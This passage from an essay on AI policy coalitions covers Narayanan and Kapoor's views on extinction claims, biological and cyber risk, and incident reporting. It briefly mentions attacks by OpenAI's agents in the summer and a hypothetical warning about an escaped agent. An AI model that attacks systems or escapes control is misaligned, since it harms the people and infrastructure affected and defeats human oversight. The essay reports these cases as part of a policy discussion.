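Nearly all of these proposals treat the dispute as having two sides, but Texas Public Radio's guide to the debate describes many more. "Effective accelerationists" want AI to advance as fast as possible, and the "tech right" adds that regulation would help China. Part of President Trump's base fears that powerful technology companies could undermine the US economy. A reporting law might therefore win support from conservative populists unfamiliar with either community's research, and its strongest opponents may be people who think both communities exaggerate.

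Narayanan and Kapoor would divide the communities by what people want to do about particular dangers. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they called in 2026 for more protection against catastrophes and credited effective altruists with championing preparation for pandemics. But they reject longtermism and consider predictions of extinction sincere but wrong, and harmful to AI safety. They also object to treating AI's contribution to biological risk as a problem for alignment research; in their view, AI amplifies weaknesses that society already had.

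This leaves room for a coalition with much of the safety community on pandemics and cyberattacks, though not on superintelligence. It also suggests that some of the most important missing partners are outside both communities. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that cybersecurity researchers, who have the skills to study whether swarms of AI agents could bring down much of the internet, don't seem to think the question is worth their time. Insurers have noticed the danger, and the insurance market Lloyd's already declines to cover severe state-backed cyberattacks. Incident reports would be useful to both groups. A hospital's security team, for example, could act on a warning about an escaped agent without a view on superintelligence.

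Such partners matter because very few people consider AI their top concern. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Gallup polls in which only about half a percent of Americans named AI or the advance of computers as the country's most important problem, though many express concern when asked about it. They also observe that the attacks by OpenAI's agents in the summer got far less coverage than Coxon's resignation and his predictions of extinction. A campaign for incident reporting would therefore face an awkward choice, because its potential members are least likely to agree on the warnings that attract the most attention.
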